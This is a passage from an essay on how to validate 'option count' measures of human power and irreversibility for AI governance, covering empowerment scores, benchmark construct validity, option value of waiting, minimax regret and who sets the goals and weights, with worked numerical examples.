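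Passing such a test shows only that a program calculates its formula correctly, and different formulas give conflicting results. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calculates three exact scores for 50,000 random states, in each of which a person has eight actions and five possible outcomes. The scores are empowerment, a score based on Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, and "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens.

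Two scores put a pair of states in the same order about 79 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the scores compared. In groups of 50 states, the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation 58 per cent of the time, and on both goal revelation and the power-based score 42 per cent of the time. Chance would give 2 per cent, so the scores clearly have something in common. But a government looking for the single best policy could get a different answer by using a different score.

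These worlds also favoured agreement, because every outcome was something the person might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe another world in which an assistant can give a person control over either seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals or the four things she might want. Over three steps, empowerment is 9 bits with the switches and 3.7 bits with the goals. Goal revelation fails in a different case. If somebody swaps two buttons so that each does what the other did, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the person's chance of getting what she wants falls from 90 per cent to zero. Any test of an option count should include both cases.

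### Wealth and computing power

Rich people and large AI models can do more than others, so a good option count should rise with money and computing power, but there is a danger that it measures only these.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in benchmarks. Researchers had used a statistical method from psychology to extract a few underlying abilities from many scores, but the main "ability" appears to represent model size. Kearns instead assumes that size influences ability, and that ability influences scores, with some measurement error. This approach fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the method from psychology. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing computer-science method, which extracts abilities from scores without allowing for measurement error.

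Researchers could do something similar with a few hundred towns, recording each town's option count and average income and checking whether the count helps predict something else, such as how often residents who ask for a human review get one. A correlation of 0.95 with income would leave only about 10 per cent of the variation in the count unexplained by income. The count fails if income alone predicts the reviews just as well, or if two equally rich towns score the same although one has a single supplier and the other has three.

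Nobody seems to have tried this with people's options, but there is a little evidence for AI agents. In Song and colleagues' games, empowerment rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family but not in the Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 families, so empowerment was not simply a measure of size.

### Decisions that proved hard to undo

The most persuasive test would use past decisions, perhaps 200 of them, all at least thirty years old, such as choices of rail gauge, pension rules and exclusive contracts. One team would score each decision using only documents from the time. Another, without seeing the scores, would record how long a reversal took and what it cost. The researchers would then sort the decisions into 100 pairs and check how often the scores correctly predicted which decision was harder to reverse. Guessing would get about 50 right, give or take 5, so 55 would be little evidence that the count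 works. The count would also fail if it did no better than asking an experienced official how long each decision would take to undo.

If researchers choose famous cases of lock-in, the scorers will already know the outcomes, which will also be in the training data of any language model they use. Close referendums avoid part of this problem, because measures that narrowly pass and measures that narrowly fail start with similar support. In US states, policies that narrowly passed were much more likely to be in force decades later than policies that narrowly failed. But a policy can last because voters like it rather than because it is hard to repeal, so the second team would still have to look for serious attempts at reversal.

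No published study appears to have tested an option count this way. The tests of phylogenetic diversity against species' traits and known uses come closest, but they compared sets of species rather than decisions.

### Honest error ranges

A 90 per cent range should contain the true value about nine times in ten. To test this, researchers could ask a count's designers for 90 per cent ranges on 100 quantities that someone can check later, such as exact counts in small worlds or the time a city takes to replace a supplier. If only 70 of the ranges contain the true value, the ranges are too narrow. They also need to be narrow enough to be useful, because a range like "between 80 and a billion" could contain the true value every time without helping anyone.

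The ranges also have to cover the analyst's choices. The ranking of the city's two plans reverses when ζ rises from 1 to 2, and an error range calculated at one value of ζ would not show that, however many residents the city surveyed. Existing work rarely covers such choices. Song and colleagues' error bars for websites, for example, show only how much the estimates varied across three training runs of EELMA. Even well-calibrated ranges in small worlds would be weak evidence about a country's future, where the largest errors probably come from developments that nobody put in the model.

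### Whether waiting teaches anything

A count that passed all these tests might still not improve decisions, because economists already have a way to value keeping an option open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year introduced what the OECD calls quasi-option value, the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

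Suppose the city can deploy an AI system to decide benefit claims, but could never withdraw it. The system has a 0.6 chance of working well, which would be worth 10, and a 0.4 chance of working badly, which would be worth −20. Deploying it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Waiting a year loses 1. If the city will learn during that year whether the system works, it will deploy it only if it does, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. If the city will learn nothing, it will turn the system down next year because deployment will look as bad as it does now, so waiting is worth −1.

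In both cases the city will have the same two options next year, to deploy or not. An option count therefore gives both cases the same score, even though waiting is the best choice in one and a waste of money in the other.

Learning raises the value of waiting by 6, from −1 to 5. It raises the value of the city's best choice by only 5, because a city that expected to learn nothing could drop the project today and get zero. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that these two quantities are distinct, although one bounds the other. Some of the results change when a project can go ahead in part.

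Going ahead in part is often the only way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, points out that waiting keeps a firm flexible but builds no capability, while a pilot teaches the firm about its own operations. Suppose the city would learn nothing by waiting but could run a pilot at a cost of 2. If the pilot always gives the right answer, it is worth 6 − 2 = 4. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 − 2 = 1.2, and below about 71 per cent it isn't worth running.

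The same paper repeats a warning from research on business investment that a series of decisions does not always contain a real option. To have one, a firm needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss if it doesn't act, and a real decision to make when the time comes. For example, a pilot doesn't meet the last condition if no mayor would dare to cancel it.

This also explains much of the appeal of Winter and Bullock's programme. Reporting duties and government testing help ensure that a government learns something while it waits. In the example, they could raise the figure from −1 to 5 without adding any options.

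### Methods that need no count

Calculating whether waiting is worthwhile requires probabilities, which nobody can supply with much confidence for advanced AI. Planners already have other methods for deep uncertainty, where people do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on how the world works, so option counting is not the only way to proceed without probabilities.

The max-min rule selects the policy with the best worst case. The minimax regret rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the city could have done in a scenario had it known that scenario would occur. The table applies both rules to the example.

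| Choice | Result if the system works | Result if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Wait and learn nothing | −1 | −1 | 11 |

Under max-min, the city would never deploy, because the worst result of never deploying is zero. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economy, criticizes max-min as often too cautious, which fits this result. Under minimax regret, the city would wait if it will learn the truth, and never deploy if it won't. Minimax regret therefore separates the two cases that an option count treats as equal, and it uses neither probabilities nor a list of next year's options.

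Climate researchers have applied the rule on a large scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) drew 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them and tested how each policy performed if a different model was right. According to its title, robust policies cut emissions faster.

Minimax regret has the same weakness as option counts. Adding a policy nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the city can't learn anything by waiting, so the rule favours never deploying. Someone then proposes a much bolder system that would gain 40 if it worked and lose 60 if it didn't. The largest regrets become 30 for the original system, 40 for never deploying and 60 for the bold system. The rule now favours deploying the original system, although nothing about that system has changed. Calculating regret also requires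 a value for every outcome, so people who disagree about what is good will get different regrets for the same policy.

Robust decision-making is less mechanical. Analysts run a proposed policy through many scenarios, look for the conditions under which it fails, and then repair it or prepare a fallback. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this approach for the most advanced AI. It argues that AI companies' safety policies control each company's own releases well but adapt poorly when conditions change across the field. It also says that planners who rely on a single set of assumptions either fail to agree on them or become overconfident. Unimagined futures remain a problem, since analysts can test only the scenarios they have. But officials can learn what to fix from a list of conditions in which a policy fails, which they can't do from a low option count.

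An experiment could test whether an option count improves decisions, though none seems to have been done yet. Researchers would give panels of officials the same twenty decisions in a simulated country. Some panels would see a table of regrets and a list of failure conditions, and others would see an option count as well. The count would fail the test if the second group chose no better, or if they chose worse because they focused too much on one impressive number.

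### Who sets the goals and the weights

A count could predict outcomes well and still rest on goals that residents reject. Heitzig and Potham's objective contains six numbers that they describe as normative. These set how fast a person's goals lose value with delay, how much the system discounts the future, how much reliability matters, and how strongly the system avoids inequality between people, inequality over time, and uncertainty. No experiment can show how strongly a city should avoid inequality. Somebody must also choose the goals, the grain and the model of human behaviour.

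Two honest lists of goals can give opposite results for the same reform. Suppose a reform raises the attainability of each of four online services from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of home visits from 0.9 to 0.5. With ζ at 2, the improved online services add 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 to a resident's effective number and the loss of home visits subtracts 0.56, so the reform passes. Disabled residents might object that a visit about medical care and a visit about benefits are separate goals. If the city lists them separately, the loss doubles to 1.12 and the reform fails.

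In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues want overseers to specify a procedure before they fix a metric. The procedure would settle who takes part, what counts as evidence of harm and who has standing to raise the question. They cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan in advance, stating which changes a system may undergo and how the makers will validate them. A city could similarly publish its goals, grain and weights, and the conditions for revising them, before it sees any bids.

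Residents also need a practical way to contest the choices. They should be able to submit another list of goals and have the city rerun the calculation at its own expense, because few residents' groups could pay for it themselves. If a reasonable list reverses the ranking, officials should report that the count doesn't settle the matter and defend their choice on other grounds. Someone would still have to judge which lists are reasonable, and a panel of residents seems better placed to do that than the department that wants the reform.

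### Evidence for each use

How much evidence a count needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. The table suggests a minimum for four uses.

| Use | Evidence needed | If the count is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question on a checklist | None, since it needs no number | An official spends an hour on a harmless decision |
| Figure in a policy assessment | Stable under redescription, accurate in small worlds, honest error ranges | Officials can overrule it |
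| Trigger for a full review | Also adds something to wealth, and picks out past decisions that were hard to reverse | Delay, or a bad decision that nobody reviews |
| Binding threshold | Also improves on regret and robust decision-making, holds up when people try to game it, and allows appeals | The law blocks a good policy or permits a bad one |

Governments can ask the checklist question now: does this decision remove a choice that would be hard to restore, and whose choice is it?

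Decisions that are very hard to reverse are probably rare, so a count that is accurate enough to trigger a review may not be accurate enough to set a binding threshold. Suppose such decisions make up 5 per cent of 1,000, and a threshold flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 40 decisions correctly and 95 by mistake, so about 70 per cent of the flags are mistaken. A city could accept that if a flag led to a two-week review, but not if it led to a ban.

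Waiting for this much evidence is itself risky, since harm may occur before the studies are finished. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that policymakers need the capacity to act early, respond quickly to changing conditions and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. A government that needs a binding rule soon can base it on something narrower than an option count. For example, it could forbid hospitals to rely on an AI supplier unless they have shown in a practice run that they could replace it within the contract's notice period.
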